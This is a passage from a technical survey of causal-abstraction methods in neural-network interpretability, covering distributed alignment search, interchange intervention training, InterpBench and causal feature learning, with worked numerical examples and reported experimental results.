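3. Multiply both vectors by the rotation matrix R.
4. Replace the k coordinates assigned to X in the base's rotated vector with those of the source.
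5. Multiply the result by R⁻¹ to rotate it back, and let the network finish its computation.
6. Compare the network's output with the recorded one, and adjust R to reduce the difference.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula:

new activation = R⁻¹ [ keep(R h_b) + take(R h_s) ]

where "take" sets every coordinate to zero except the k assigned to X, and "keep" sets only those k to zero. To test several variables at once, the researcher gives each its own coordinates and its own source input.

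Gradient descent works here because the output changes smoothly with the rotation. The table shows the small network's output after each of two swaps, for axes turned by different angles. The algorithm predicts "true" for both swaps, so both outputs should be above 0.

| Axes turned by | V₁ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) | V₂ from (1, 1) into (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.28 |
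| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30° | 0.14 | −0.16 |

The first swap fails if the axes turn too little, and the second fails if they turn too far, so the search has to find an angle at which both work.

The researcher supplies the whole high-level model, including its variables, their possible values and their mechanisms. The researcher also chooses the layer, the tokens, the number k and the inputs for the swaps. The search learns only R, which specifies where in the chosen activations each variable is stored, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. It therefore cannot discover a variable that nobody has proposed or correct a wrong mechanism, and can only return a low score.

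### Equality of equalities

The main test uses the hierarchical equality task from the earlier hand-built example, where the answer is "true" if both pairs of objects match or neither does. This time Geiger and colleagues trained an ordinary three-layer network, which was perfectly accurate even on objects it had not seen in training. They then compared three candidate algorithms. The first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The second stores only whether the left pair matches, and the third stores only the identity of the first object. All three give the right answer on every input, because the final step computes whatever was not stored earlier.

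In the first layer, the algorithm with both equality relations scored between 88% and 100%, depending on the size of the layer and on k. The best score for groups of neurons was 60%, and the assignment of single neurons closest to the learned rotation scored 73%. The left relation alone scored between 85% and 99%, as expected if the network computes both relations. The identity of the first object scored about 50%, which is chance. By the third layer, every candidate was near chance. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the swaps used to fit the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated, but that applies equally to the score for the first object's identity.

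Coordinates could score 100% by holding either the relation between the two objects of the left pair or the objects themselves, since swapping both objects also swaps their relation. To distinguish these cases, Geiger and colleagues searched within the coordinates for the left relation for a second rotation that would isolate the first object. It scored about 50%, so the network seems to have stored the relation without the objects.

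The same check gave the opposite result for a BERT model trained on natural language inference. In each example, the two sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the answer depends on whether one word implies the other and on whether the sentences contain "not". The search found both variables in layer 9 with 100% accuracy. But the coordinates for the relation between the words split into parts for the individual words, with accuracies of 97% to 98%. These coordinates therefore stored the two words rather than their relation, and the network presumably compared the words later.

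Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise the score above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large enough random network contains some directions that happen to change the output in the desired way.

### Comparing prices in Alpaca

The original search requires a separate run for every value of k. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step so that they could study Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 activations per token in each layer. Their version, Boundless distributed alignment search, learns where each variable's block of coordinates begins and ends. During training, coordinate i of the source counts with the weight

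weight = σ((i − start)/β) × σ((end − i)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For a block from 0 to 400 and β = 50, coordinate 390 has a weight of about 0.55 and coordinate 410 about 0.45, so gradient descent can tell whether moving the boundary would help. Wu and colleagues gradually lowered β from 50 to 0.1, at which point nearly every weight is 0 or 1. In successful runs, each variable ended up with 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

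The task is to say whether an amount lies between two prices, and Alpaca gets it right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms:

| Candidate | What the swapped variables hold | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% |
| Left and right boundary | That, and whether the amount is below the upper price | 86% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two prices | 70% |
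| Bracket identity | The two prices together, as an interval | 72% |

One of their examples shows why a successful swap is informative. The base has prices of 2.50 and 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, while the source has prices of 3.50 and 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. The right answer to both prompts is "no". But the source's amount is above its lower price, and swapping that fact into the base should produce "yes", because 1.50 is below the base's upper price of 7.50. Copying the answer to either prompt could not produce that "yes".

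All four algorithms always give the right answer, so Alpaca's own mistakes limit how well any of them can match it. A score can still exceed 85%, because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. A random rotation scores about 50% for the two boundary candidates and 60% for midpoint distance and bracket identity, so the search improved the scores of the latter two by only 10 to 12 points. The two successful candidates are compatible, because the left boundary algorithm is a less detailed description of a model that checks both boundaries.

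Each score is the best over all the layers and tokens tested, which favours lucky results. Wu and colleagues therefore tested whether a fixed rotation would carry over to new prompts. A rotation fitted for the left boundary with the prices 5.49 and 8.49 scored 94% on those prices and 95% on 2.51 and 5.51. For both boundaries, the score fell only to 83% when irrelevant sentences such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights" preceded the prompt, and also when the model had to answer "True" or "False". They also ran the search on an untrained model of the same size, where the best score was 69%, about what a constant answer would get. The rotation found in the untrained model scored 0% in every transfer test, so a high score on the original prompts alone would have been weak evidence.

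### Three explanations of pronoun use

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared distributed alignment search with other ways of locating variables on a shared set of tasks, and the search did best. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many rarely active features without a proposed variable to guide them, did no better than single neurons. The search has an advantage here because it is trained on the kind of intervention that the benchmark uses for scoring.

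In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (June 2026), Trinley, Alabi and colleagues applied the Boundless search to three explanations of the same behaviour. They gave language models short texts that introduce a technician as "they", mention a customer as "she", and then leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. A model might retrieve the pronoun bound to the technician ("they"), repeat the most recent one ("she"), or follow a stereotype about technicians ("he"). The researchers searched for each of these mechanisms in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

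Every mechanism succeeded to some extent in every model, with best scores from 60% to 100%. Trinley and colleagues then trained new rotations on three datasets, each designed to isolate one mechanism. In Qwen2.5-7B, even these datasets barely distinguished the mechanisms, as all nine combinations of mechanism and dataset scored between 82% and 100%.

In their most useful test, Trinley and colleagues froze each rotation and applied it to the other datasets. The rotations for binding and stereotype tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, but the rotation for recency behaved differently. In Gemma-2-9B, for instance, it scored 99% on one dataset and 0% on another. This test supports only two separable subspaces, one for recency and one that binding and stereotype largely share, although the paper describes three. Their analysis of attention heads, the components that move information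 between tokens, also suggests two.

They also fitted a formula that predicts each model's probabilities for "he", "she" and "they" from the three mechanisms combined. Its predictions were 91.5% to 99.5% similar to the distributions they measured after swapping whole activations. This similarity doesn't measure the accuracy of the learned rotations. In OLMo-2-7B, binding had the highest score in the initial search, at 94%, but leaving it out of the formula didn't change the similarity. Coordinates that can change an answer when swapped may contribute little when nobody intervenes, a problem that later research on misleading subspaces examines.

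### A carry that the search could not move

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, reported a clear failure with the carry in column addition, for instance the 1 that passes to the tens column when the units add up to 17. Dalton studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning and again after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Linear probes at the end of the prompt predicted the carry into a column with 71% accuracy after fine-tuning and 74% after reinforcement learning, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

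The Boundless search used pairs of four-digit additions in which only one of the two carried a 1 into a given column. For example, suppose the base is 2314 + 1423 = 3737 and the source is 5239 + 1428 = 6667. Both answers end in 7, but only the source carries a 1 into the tens column. Swapping the source's carry into the base should change the tens digit from 3 to 4, giving 3747. Dalton counted a swap as successful only if the model wrote exactly the predicted number.

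Dalton trained the rotations on 1,024 pairs and tested them on 64 others. The swap succeeded for one pair (1.6%) at the earlier stage of training and for eight pairs (12.5%) at the later one. These scores are very low, although they are not comparable with scores on yes-or-no tasks, where chance is about 50%, because a swap that did nothing would score 0% on this test. The scores were also low (3.1% and 9.4%) on the 256 pairs that Dalton used to choose among layers and runs, so the small test set does not explain them. At the earlier stage, the other digits stayed the same after the swap in only 62.5% of cases. The learned blocks covered about half of the coordinates, compared with 5% to 10% in Alpaca.

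### What a failed search refutes

A single mismatch refutes the claim that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network under a particular rotation of particular activations. The claim that some rotation somewhere in the network would work is much harder to refute. Wu and colleagues note that a failed search doesn't prove that the causal structure is missing, though a score of 100% does show that they have found a correct one, which may not be the only one.

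Dalton's results do not show which of three possible explanations accounts for the failed search. Gradient descent may have settled on a poor rotation, which is why researchers run each search several times and keep the best result. Dalton may also have searched in the wrong place. He tried four layers and two positions in the text, but a model that writes out its working could spread the carry over several tokens or reread it from what it has already written. Or the model may not use carries in the way the algorithm assumes, in which case there was no matching variable to find.

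A second experiment narrows down the possible explanations slightly. Dalton copied the complete layer 27 activations of the eight tokens just before the relevant column, so the test did not depend on finding a rotation. In 64 further pairs, the model never produced the predicted answer, although the digits outside the target column stayed the same in 92% of cases. A bad search therefore cannot explain the failure at that site, but the carry could still be stored at other tokens or layers.

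Failing to find a variable is stronger evidence against an algorithm if the search would have found the variable had it been there. In Alpaca, the method failed to find midpoint distance and bracket identity in the same layers and tokens where it found the boundary checks. In the hierarchical equality network, the search failed to find the identity of the first object in the layer where it found the equality relations. These failures are fairly strong evidence, at least against variables stored in a similar way to the ones that were found. Dalton's search is weaker evidence because it looked only for the carry, so its failure can't be compared with a success on another variable.

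The variable may also be stored in a way that no rotation can isolate. Kim cites research showing that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose that two numbers define a point on a plane, whose angle stores one variable and whose distance from the centre stores another. The base is at (1, 0), with an angle of 0° and a distance of 1, and the source is at (0, 2), with an angle of 90° and a distance of 2. Swapping only the angle should give (0, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (0, 0), swapping the second gives (1, 2), and swapping a single coordinate after rotating the axes never gives (0, 1) either. Changing to polar coordinates, which is invertible everywhere except at the centre, makes the angle a separate coordinate that can be swapped alone.

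Geiger and colleagues noted in 2023 that their method could replace its rotation with any invertible and differentiable map, though such maps are harder to compute. Kim uses an invertible neural network instead of the rotation and trains it on the results of swaps while keeping the language model frozen. In experiments on whether two language models refuse a request, this map controlled the behaviour far better than a linear map trained the same way. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) also report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team's non-linear maps significantly improved results on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

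These gains make a successful test harder to interpret. A rotation can only turn the activations, so a wrong algorithm has a real chance of failing the test. A more flexible map can do some of the computation itself, and under mild assumptions, a completely unrestricted map can provably match any network to any algorithm.

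## Training a network to follow a chosen causal model

When a swap test fails, the researcher can discard the algorithm, look for its variables elsewhere in the network, or change the network until it passes. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues presented in 2022, changes the network. The researcher first chooses which units should carry each variable. Training then runs the same swaps as the test and adjusts the weights whenever the network's output differs from the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search instead keeps the weights fixed and learns where each variable is.

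The training objective for a variable X is

loss = Σ over all b, s of Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, X), IntInv(L, b, s, Π(X)) )

where H is the algorithm, L is the network and Π(X) is the group of units assigned to X. This is nearly the formula for interchange intervention accuracy. The difference is that accuracy counts matches, and a count doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so the loss instead measures how far the network's scores for each answer are from the algorithm's answer. Researchers usually add an ordinary task loss, which trains the network on inputs without any swap.

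### One update

A single training step goes as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on the base input with X set to its source value. The result is the target.
2. Run the network on the source input and store the activations of Π(X).
3. Run the network on the base input, overwrite Π(X) with the stored activations, and let the network finish.
4. Compare its output with the target and change the weights to reduce the difference.

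The weights above the swap take part in only one computation that affects the output, the end of the base run. The weights below the swap take part in two, because they produce the stored activations from the source input and all the other activations from the base input. Changing one of these weights can therefore affect the output by two routes, and its gradient is the sum of both:

gradient = effect through the swapped units (source run) + effect through the other units (base run)

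The source part trains the lower layers to put the right value into Π(X). Without it, the interchange loss would only train the upper layers to use whatever value Π(X) held.

### Repairing the conjunction network

The first conjunction network, which outputs "true" if z = h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above 0, fails six of its 32 swaps. In one of them, the base (0, 1) receives h₁ from the source (1, 0). The algorithm outputs "true", but the network has z = 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false".

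Geiger and colleagues apply one training step to such a swap. Their numbers match a logistic loss with a step size of 0.1. Under this loss, the network's probability for "true" is σ(−0.05) = 0.4875, which is 0.5125 below 1. Each parameter then moves by 0.1 × 0.5125, or about 0.051, times the rate at which z increases with that parameter.

| Parameter | Before | Effect on z | After |
|---|---|---|---|
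| Weight from a to h₁ | 0.45 | 1 (a is 1 in the source) | 0.5012 |
| Weight from b to h₁ | 0.05 | 0 (b is 0 in the source) | 0.05 |
| Weight from a to h₂ | 0.05 | 0 (a is 0 in the base) | 0.05 |
| Weight from b to h₂ | 0.5 | 1 (b is 1 in the base) | 0.5512 |
| Output weight on h₁ | 1 | 0.45 | 1.0231 |
| Output weight on h₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0256 |
| Constant | −1 | 1 | −0.9488 |

The same swap now gives z = 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488 = 0.13, so the network outputs "true". Every other swap that should give "true" has a z at least as high, and every swap that should give "false" has a z of −0.28 or lower. The step therefore raises the score from 26 to 32 out of 32, and the network is still correct on all four ordinary inputs.

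The two weights of 0.05 that caused the failures haven't changed, so h₁ still depends slightly on b and h₂ on a. The step only widened the margin enough that these dependencies no longer affect any answer. This network is also too small to show a weight receiving gradients from both runs, since the weights into h₁ receive them only from the source run and those into h₂ only from the base run. In a deeper network, an early weight usually feeds both swapped and unswapped units, so it receives gradients from both runs.

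### What a loss of zero guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The proof assumes that the loss for each pair of inputs is never negative, and is zero only if the network's output translates to the algorithm's output. If the sum of these losses is zero, each of them is zero, so the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs.

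The guarantee covers the researcher's chosen alignment and a version of the algorithm whose only intermediate variable is X. To cover swaps of several variables at once from different sources, the loss needs more terms. The sum includes each input paired with itself, a swap that changes nothing, so zero loss also guarantees that the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

A network can pass every swap without reaching zero loss. The repaired conjunction network does so, but its loss on the swap above is still 0.63, down from 0.72. This kind of loss is zero only if the right answer has a probability of exactly 1, which no finite weights produce. However, a loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, on every single pair guarantees that every swap succeeds. This is because when the network gives a wrong answer, the right one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln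 2.

The guarantee depends on covering every pair of inputs, which is hard. One of the experiments below has 500,000 training examples, which form 250 billion ordered pairs. Geiger and colleagues sampled 50,000 base inputs with 20 sources each, or one pair in 250,000. A low loss on such a sample does not provide the guarantee.

### Four digits and a pointer

In the first of their three experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on squares of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer. A value of 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left and 7 to 9 the bottom-right, and the network has to name the selected digit. The causal model has a variable for each digit's value and a rule that selects the digit the pointer indicates. Geiger and colleagues assigned each variable to the matching quadrant of an early layer.

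The training data never has a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 in the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 in the bottom right. The test therefore measures whether the network can recognize a digit in a position where that digit never appeared in training.

An ordinary swap doesn't help with this, because it copies the top-right quadrant of one training image into the top-right quadrant of another, and neither quadrant contains a 2. Because all four variables have the same type, a digit from 0 to 9, Geiger and colleagues also used typed swaps, which copy the activations for one variable into the place of another. A typed swap can move a 2 from the pointer's quadrant to the top right, and the causal model supplies the correct answer.

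They compared this method with two others that use the same causal model. Multi-task training adds a linear classifier to identify the digit in each quadrant, and uses the classifier's errors to update the network. Data augmentation pastes a quadrant from one image into another and labels the result using the causal model.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Interchange accuracy on test data (%) |
|---|---|---|
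| Standard | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| Interchange, without typed swaps | 0.09 | 16.88 |
| Interchange | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| Interchange and multi-task | 96.01 | 96.64 |

All six networks were over 99% accurate on the training data. Typed swaps and data augmentation both give the network information about a 2 in the top right, while standard training gives it none, which helps explain the large jump from 0% to 94%. Comparing typed swaps with augmentation better measures what swapping activations adds beyond swapping pieces of images, a gain of about three percentage points.

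The standard network scored 88.80% on interchange interventions with training images, although it had not been trained on these interventions. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to convolution, which keeps information near its place in the image. Training a network to follow the causal model worked only when the alignment placed each quadrant of activations directly above its own digit, and it was ineffective in layers closer to the output.

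Language models read words in chunks of several letters and often don't reliably learn which letters a chunk contains. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) gives every letter its own 16 coordinates in the hidden state and also trains the model with typed swaps, here between letter positions. For example, when the task is to reverse a string, a swap replaces the last letter of "abc" with the first letter of "def", and the model should then write "dba".

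### Navigation and sentence pairs

The second experiment uses ReaSCAN, a benchmark in which a network reads a command and a map of a grid, then writes the moves that take an agent to the right object. The causal model extracts the object's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object, and computes its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. Geiger and colleagues gave each of the three properties 25 coordinates of one hidden vector, and gave each distance 50 of the 100 coordinates of another vector.

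Each of the four tests uses a kind of example left out of training. In the first, the target object is a yellow square, after training on yellow circles and red squares. In the second, it is a small cylinder. In the third, it lies south-west of the agent, and in the fourth, the route needs 11 to 13 actions, after training on routes of at most 10. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs.

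| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Multi-task | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Interchange | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| Interchange and multi-task | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

Interchange training clearly helps with new sizes, but for new colours multi-task training alone does about as well. Directions and lengths remain hard for every method. The best network's interchange accuracy is 11.8% for directions and 8.5% for lengths, compared with 70.7% for colours and 75.3% for sizes. Training therefore did not get the network to follow the causal model in general, and the model poorly describes how the network handles a long route.

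The third experiment again uses natural language inference with sentences containing several quantifiers, on which an ordinarily trained BERT model had reached about 90%. The causal model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread". Geiger and colleagues assigned this variable to the activations at the first sentence's verb, in one of six layers. From layer 6 onward, the network's ordinary accuracy and interchange accuracy were both close to 100%.

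The network trained with data augmentation also gave perfect answers here, but its interchange accuracy was very low. A network can therefore learn the task completely without storing the relation at the verb. It may still compute the relation elsewhere, because the score tests only the location the researchers chose for their own training. Data augmentation does not train the network to use that location.

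### Penalising effects outside the alignment

Interchange training never intervenes on units that the researcher hasn't assigned to a variable. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that these units can still contribute to the computation. Suppose the algorithm computes V = 3x + 2 and outputs V. The network has a unit A = 3x + 2 assigned to V and two unassigned units, U₁ = x and U₂ = −x, and it outputs A + U₁ + U₂. U₁ and U₂ cancel out, so the network gives the right answer for every x. Swapping A from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1 gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, as the algorithm predicts. But swapping U₁ instead gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, when the output should stay 5 because nothing in the algorithm corresponds to U₁.

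Strict interchange intervention training adds a loss for every unassigned component U:

strictness loss = Σ over b, s of Loss( correct output for b, IntInv(L, b, s, U) )

Swapping such a component should not change the answer, and any change counts as an error. In the example, the penalty would push the weights on U₁ and U₂ towards zero.

Gupta and colleagues use the strict method to build networks whose algorithm is known. They start from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer. Most weights in the compiled networks are zero, which makes these networks a poor test of methods meant for ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore train a new, larger transformer to follow each compiled network, assigning every attention head of the compiled network to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one. They train it until all swaps of assigned components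 match and no swap of an unassigned component changes the answer on the validation data. The InterpBench collection contains 86 such networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs.

Swapping components outside the intended algorithm often changed the output of networks trained with ordinary interchange training, but rarely did so in networks trained with the strict version, whose weights were distributed much like those of a normally trained transformer. Gupta and colleagues then used 16 of the networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. A method that tests connections by intervening on them clearly beat one that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits researchers had found by hand, could not tell which of the two was better.

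Other researchers have since reused the collection. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) takes 84 of the circuits, labels the roles of 163 components, and tests whether language-model agents can identify them. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied strict training to 30 further programs but kept only the 8 networks that passed their check of how well each reproduced its program. Strict training can therefore fail even on small programs.

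The known answer also has limits. Only the assigned components matter when an experimenter replaces a component's activation with its average, but unassigned components can also matter when the replacement is zero. This is because the strictness loss only prevents variation in an unassigned component from changing the network's output, so the component may still add a constant that the rest of the network relies on. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", though they add that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable. They also found unusually small gradients in these networks, perhaps because training continued to a perfect score. This could make gradient-based methods perform worse than they would on an ordinary network.

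### Explanation models that mirror a classifier

Some researchers leave the network they want to explain unchanged and train a second network to imitate it under swaps. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* for classifiers that predict a restaurant review's star rating. Their proxy starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to give the same ratings. They reserve some of its units for each of four concepts: food, service, noise and ambiance. If they replace the service units' values with those from a review that complains about the service, the proxy should give the rating that the classifier gives to the original review edited to describe bad service.

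The change in the proxy's rating after a swap estimates how much the concept matters to the classifier. For a BERT classifier, the average error of this estimate was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Extra data explains little of this gain, since one earlier method's error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73 when it also received the edited reviews. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues mainly credit their training objective, which directly trains the proxy to reproduce changes in the classifier's ratings. Prompting GPT-3 to write the edited review worked nearly as well as the proxies when GPT-3 had human-edited examples to imitate.

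Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, go further and generate explanations in words. Their classifiers judge combinations of images and text, for example whether a meme is offensive. The explainer passes the classifier's hidden vector to GPT-2, which writes a sentence. Another component turns GPT-2's word scores back into a vector, and a copy of the classifier's final layers predicts the answer from that vector. Training combines four losses:

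- GPT-2 should write sentences like those in a set of reference explanations.
- The copy should give the same answer as the classifier.
- The copy should give the same output as the classifier after a swap of a random 20% of the neurons in both.
- The copy's weights should be close to the classifier's weights.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that this makes the explainer a causal abstraction of the classifier. They measure its faithfulness by altering the hidden vector until the classifier changes its answer, then checking whether the explainer's output changes too. Across four classifiers and three datasets, the full method had the best combined score in 10 of 12 cases. The scores ranged from 25% to 81%, so the match is far from exact.

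Even an exact match would not show that GPT-2's sentence, the only part the user reads, states the classifier's reasons. The swaps align the copied layers with the original ones, but no loss trains the sentence to give those reasons. When asked whether a storm was going on in a picture, one classifier answered "yes", and the explainer wrote "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier relies on a shortcut. It may, but their score only measures whether the explainer and the classifier reach the same answer. To test the reason, one would have to show the classifier the same scene in colour.

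### The cost in task performance

There is little sign that imposing a causal model makes a network worse at its task. In the digit experiment, accuracy on the training data was 99.6% with interchange training and 99.1% without it. The proxies for restaurant reviews, when trained with human-edited reviews, had F1 scores of 0.69, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.59 for four types of network, while the original classifiers had 0.70, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) trained small language models to imitate a larger one, and also to respond to swaps as the larger one does. These models predicted missing words better than models trained by ordinary imitation, and did better on three sets of language tasks. The causal model there was another neural network, however, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether imposing a readable algorithm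 harms performance.

A badly chosen alignment does hurt performance. In the inference experiment, assigning the relation to one of BERT's first few layers lowered ordinary accuracy as well, presumably because the network could not work out the relation that early. With CAuSE, the generated explanations shared fewer words with the reference explanations than when training used the reference explanations alone. For one classifier for questions about images, this overlap fell from 0.55 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the average drop was much smaller.

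The method also needs more computation, since each step involves two inputs. Most InterpBench networks took 1 to 8 hours to train on one graphics processor. Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network, with six layers and a hidden vector of only 64 numbers, for 70 hours on a more powerful processor. All of these networks are small by current standards, and researchers knew a suitable algorithm for nearly every task beforehand. These results don't show how much computation it would take to impose a causal model on a large general-purpose language model, for which nobody could write down the full algorithm.

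### What imposed structure explains

Geiger and colleagues describe causal abstraction as an account of how a network actually produces its behaviour, rather than how it might. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes that when a researcher imposes the algorithm, the account applies to the retrained network, whose structure the researcher supplied. Success shows that some setting of the weights follows the algorithm and that gradient descent can find it. Ordinary training may well reach a different solution, as it did in the digit experiment, where the same architecture scored 20.60% without interchange training and 94.85% with it.

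*Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives a similar comparison for GPT-2, using a different kind of additional training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer components. The task is to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A published algorithm for how GPT-2 does this has an intermediate step that suppresses the repeated name. Swaps of this step matched the algorithm in 64.5% of cases in unmodified GPT-2 and in 93.0% after the additional training. Anyone who studied only the altered network would therefore overestimate how well the algorithm describes the original.

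Networks can also be trained to follow different algorithms for the same task, so success with one algorithm does not rule out the others. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates. The researchers used strict training to produce 100 transformers for each procedure, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. The internal activations still differed by procedure. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how interchangeable two groups of networks are, the sorting groups averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 with the duplicate-finding groups.

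Training can also impose a causal model that is wrong about the task. Suppose the rule for the digit pointer mistakenly sends a 4 to the top right instead of the bottom left. A network with zero interchange loss would pass every swap test but misread every image whose pointer is a 4, because zero loss also requires the network to match the causal model on ordinary inputs. Correct labels in the ordinary task loss would conflict with the faulty rule and reveal the mistake, but only if the training data included images with that pointer.

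None of this matters much if people will use the trained network itself. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues suggest that their proxies could replace the original classifiers, since they rate reviews about as well. The explanation would then describe the network in use, and nobody would need to show that the original classifier had worked the same way.

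## Learning high-level variables when part of the high-level picture is given

Researchers must write down a causal model before they can test or impose it. In climate science or neuroscience, they often have thousands of measurements but no such model. They usually know something about the higher level, though, such as which outcome they want to explain, which measurements belong together, or what the high-level values were in a few recorded cases. "Learning an abstraction" therefore covers several problems that differ in what the researcher supplies, and a method built for one often can't be used for another. Learning with no high-level information is harder and needs different assumptions.

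### Merging states that have the same effect

Causal feature learning needs little more than a division into cause and effect. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed it for images. Suppose a researcher records which image an animal sees and whether some behaviour T follows, and wants to know which feature of the image causes T. Two images i and j belong to the same high-level state if

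P(T | man(i)) = P(T | man(j))

where man(i) means setting the pixels to image i and leaving everything else alone. The high-level variable simply records which group an image belongs to.

Grouping images by the ordinary conditional probability P(T | i) can give a different result, because hidden factors may influence both the image and the behaviour. In an example from Chalupka and colleagues, a hidden coin flip adds a vertical bar to the image and also makes T more likely. A second, independent flip adds a horizontal bar, which itself makes T more likely.

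| Image | P(T) when observed | P(T) when an experimenter sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bar | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical bar | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal bar | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both bars | 1 | 5/6 |

Drawing a bar doesn't change the hidden coin, so the last column averages over heads and tails. With a horizontal bar, T has probability 2/3 on one side of the coin and 1 on the other, which averages to 5/6. The four groups in the observed data merge into two, and the high-level variable is whether the image has a horizontal bar. The vertical bar predicts T but has no effect on it.

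Confounding can also hide a real difference. Suppose half of all patients have a mild illness and half a severe one, and doctors tend to give drug A to mild cases and drug B to severe ones.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in mild cases | 60% | 90% |
| Recovery in severe cases | 10% | 40% |
| Mild cases among its patients | 80% | 20% |
| Recovery in the records | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery if everyone took it | 35% | 65% |

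The records show 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50% for A and 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50% for B. Grouping the drugs by these records would merge two treatments with very different effects. The merged variable would be ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol, which Eberhardt's *Causal Macro Variables* also uses as its example of merging too much.

This case depends on an exact coincidence. If B cured 41% of severe cases instead of 40%, its cure rate in the records would be 50.8%, and the drugs could be told apart. The Causal Coarsening Theorem of Chalupka and colleagues states that such coincidences occur only for a set of probability distributions with measure zero. For all other distributions, the distinctions found in observational data may include unnecessary ones, as with the bars, but they include every distinction that matters causally.

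The theorem is less reassuring in practice, because a near coincidence can do as much harm as an exact one, and it would take about 60,000 patients on each drug to tell 50% from 50.8% reliably. Eberhardt also lists three conditions for the theorem: discrete distributions, no causal feedback, and a technical assumption about confounding. The assumption about confounding matters because, when two drugs have the same recorded rate, the arithmetic alone doesn't make equal effects more likely than a coincidence. Roughly, the researcher has to assume that states look alike because they have the same effects and the same relation to the hidden causes.

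If the theorem applies, a few experiments are enough:

1. Group the low-level states by how likely T is in the existing records.
2. Pick one state from each group, set it experimentally, and measure T.
3. Merge the groups that give the same result.
4. Train a classifier to assign new states to the merged groups.

The bar example needs four experiments, however many images there are. Chalupka and colleagues tested the method on artificial images of this kind by training a network to change T while editing the image as little as possible. At first, almost 40% of its edits failed. The researchers then repeatedly added the results of failed and successful edits to the training data. After twenty rounds, about 6% failed, and the network had learned to edit horizontal bars and ignore vertical ones. They also used the editing method on handwritten digits and hired people online to judge which digit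 each edited image showed.

### El Niño in wind and temperature maps

The cause and the effect can both be high-dimensional, in which case the effect needs grouping too. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) uses 13,140 pairs of maps of the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014, one map for wind and one for sea temperature. Two temperature maps belong in the same group if, for every wind pattern, one is as likely as the other.

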